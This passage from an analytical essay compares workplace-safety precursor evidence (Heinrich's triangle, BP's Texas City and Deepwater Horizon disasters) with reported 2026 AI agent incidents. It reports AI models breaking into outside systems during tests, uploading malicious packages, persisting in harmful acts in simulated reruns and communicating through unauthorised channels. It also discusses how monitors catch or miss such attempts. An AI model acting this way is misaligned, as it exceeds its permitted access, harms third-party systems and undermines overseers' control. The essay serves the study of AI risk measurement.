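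The models are also incomplete, even after more than 40 years of work on machines whose parts engineers can test one at a time. Most of them leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately.

### Whether small accidents predict large ones

A much easier approach is to count minor accidents and assume that major ones rise and fall with them. The best-known version comes from H. W. Heinrich, a pioneer of workplace safety, who estimated in 1931 that of every 330 accidents of a similar kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

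Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, disputes both the ratio and that conclusion. Nobody has been able to find Heinrich's original data. The description of the 330 accidents also changed between editions without explanation, and eventually covered only accidents involving the same person. Taken literally, that description implies that a builder who falls from the tenth floor has a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt. Heinrich's "major injury" meant any injury reported to an insurer, so people who put a death at the top of the pyramid are misquoting the ratio.

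Manuele's best evidence comes from American insurance claims between 1999 and 2003. Claims of every size became less common, but the frequency of claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as that of claims below $2,000, so small accidents were apparently easier to prevent.

Some evidence also supports Heinrich. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) followed more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years and found that those with a larger number of minor incidents were more likely to have a death. The link was weaker for milder incidents, and whether the figures formed a triangle depended on how the researchers defined severity.

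These findings are compatible. A badly run factory probably has more cut fingers and more explosions than a well-run one, so the cuts help identify it. But giving everyone gloves will reduce the cuts without making an explosion less likely.

In March 2005, an explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people shortly after contractors there returned from a lunch celebrating their low injury rate. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and killed 11 people on the day BP officials were visiting, partly to praise its crew for avoiding injuries. The Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) found that BP and Transocean, which operated the rig, had concentrated on injury figures, which mostly capture slips, trips and falls.

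Two earlier near misses were better warnings. A little over a month before the explosion, oil or gas surged into the same well and the crew was slow to respond. Four months before the explosion, something similar happened on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea. Unlike a sprained ankle, both near misses involved the same mechanism as the disaster. Manuele makes a similar exception for frequent accidents that involve a powerful source of energy, such as heavy vehicles or live electricity, because those can easily turn out worse.

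### Which conditions AI meets

Small events are therefore useful evidence about a large one if they share its mechanism, if analysts know the steps that lead from one to the other, and if people report near misses honestly. AI meets these conditions only in part, and some kinds of incident hardly meet them at all:

| Condition | Nuclear plants | AI agents that enter outside systems | Deepfake fraud |
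|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism as the feared disaster | Yes, often the same valves and generators | Plausibly, if the feared disaster is loss of control | No |
| Known steps to the disaster | Mostly | Only the first few | No |
| Honest reporting of near misses | Compulsory for specified events | Mostly voluntary and often late | Poor |

Deepfake fraud does a lot of damage and deserves to be counted for that reason. But it is poor evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, just as sprained ankles on the Deepwater Horizon were poor evidence about the risk of a blowout.

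An analyst could begin a precursor score for break-ins by AI agents. In the case that worries Anthropic most, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository during a test, and 15 outside systems installed it. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and because that step already happened, its probability is 1. When Anthropic recreated parts of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs.

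After that, the analyst has to guess how likely such an agent is to gain lasting control of important systems, resist attempts to shut it down and cause mass deaths. Nobody has figures for these steps like those engineers can get by testing a generator a thousand times. One person might reasonably say 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a billion. Mengesha and colleagues tell analysts to abstain when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and this one spans a factor of a million.

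The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of a scale for loss of control. A shared scale helps people compare incidents, but it only ranks them and doesn't give the chance of reaching the next level.

Anthropic's search for more cases also shows how much an incident rate depends on exposure. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew of, which took place in seven test runs. That is one run in about 69 million. But most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so this figure, like the 80%, is not the "true" rate.

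### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

Many risk advocates see the incidents as early forms of the loss of control they had warned about. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, calls the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that nobody had intended the attack or was overseeing it, and that it did real harm. Hobbhahn considers this clear evidence that society doesn't yet know how to build more powerful agents safely.

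In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the attack to negligence. He points out that millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems, whereas OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them with poor containment. He compares this to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway. He thinks the attack points to "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and that companies could avoid that mayhem by following ordinary safety procedures.

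Both sides could cite Anthropic's investigation of its own four incidents. Newport could point to its conclusion that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The models never pursued goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. One model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real.

Advocates could reply that this was partly luck, because the same model carried on in most of the reruns. Mythos 5 mostly kept going even when investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed anything this serious. OpenAI says its agents also communicated through unauthorised channels, which Anthropic's did not do.

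The readings overlap more than their proponents suggest. A zoo that leaves a cage open is negligent, but how much harm follows depends on the animal. The proponents disagree mainly about future systems. Newport thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, needs many more breakthroughs and may be impossible. The incidents don't support this view, and the pace of progress in 2026 counts against it. One reader replied to Newport that the best models had gone from about 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, to solving it within the year.

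Even if we read the incident as a cybersecurity warning, future harm could still be large. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) lists hospitals, public utilities and financial firms among the organisations at greater risk if nobody heeds the warning.

How far the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising each side would have found them. Suppose you gave the advocates' view a 10% chance of being right and Newport's 90%. If advocates would have given such a break-in by 2026 a 90% chance, and someone with Newport's low opinion of the laboratories would have given it 60%, your confidence in the advocates' view should rise to about 14%. If the rival view had instead given the break-in a 5% chance, your confidence should rise to 67%. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence against people who thought agents were very unlikely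 to do this than against Newport.

### What each reading predicts

More data could separate the two readings, provided that both sides commit to predictions beforehand. These seem to follow from what they have said:

| What to measure | If loss of control is the main problem | If negligence is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins per million runs after companies isolate their tests properly | Fall at first, then return as models improve | Fall close to zero and stay there |
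| Harmful acts in the same simulated test, model by model | Stay common or become harder to detect | Fall as training improves |
| Hiding evidence, resisting shutdown, goals beyond the task | Become more common | Stay rare |
| Differences between companies | Careful companies have incidents too | Careless companies have nearly all of them |
| Type of harm | Agents gain lasting control of systems | Theft, outages and repair bills |

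In early results from Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models did something harmful in about 30% of runs instead of 80%. That supports Newport's view, although 30% is still a lot. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows whether they would have done the same to a real company.

A careful company finds more of its own incidents, so comparing companies fairly would require one outside team to search all their logs in the same way.

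### Where the arithmetic does work

The 3/*n* rule is of little use for catastrophes, but it works well for safeguards because a company can test the same safeguard against the same model thousands of times. If a monitor stops all of 3,000 independent attempts at a forbidden action, its failure rate for such attempts is probably below 1 in 1,000.

The rule also shows when a test is too small. Anthropic reports that one set of its safeguards would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. This is encouraging, but three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

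Incident data can also test advocates' more specific claims, such as that safeguards tend to fail together. Two monitors that each miss 1 attempt in 1,000 would both miss only 1 in a million if their failures were unrelated, but if the same trick gets past both, the second adds almost no protection. Real incidents are a good place to look for shared failures because designers tend to test each safeguard separately.

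None of this puts an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe. Monitors may work less well against a much more capable agent than they have against today's agents, and no incident has yet shown what such an agent would do after evading them.
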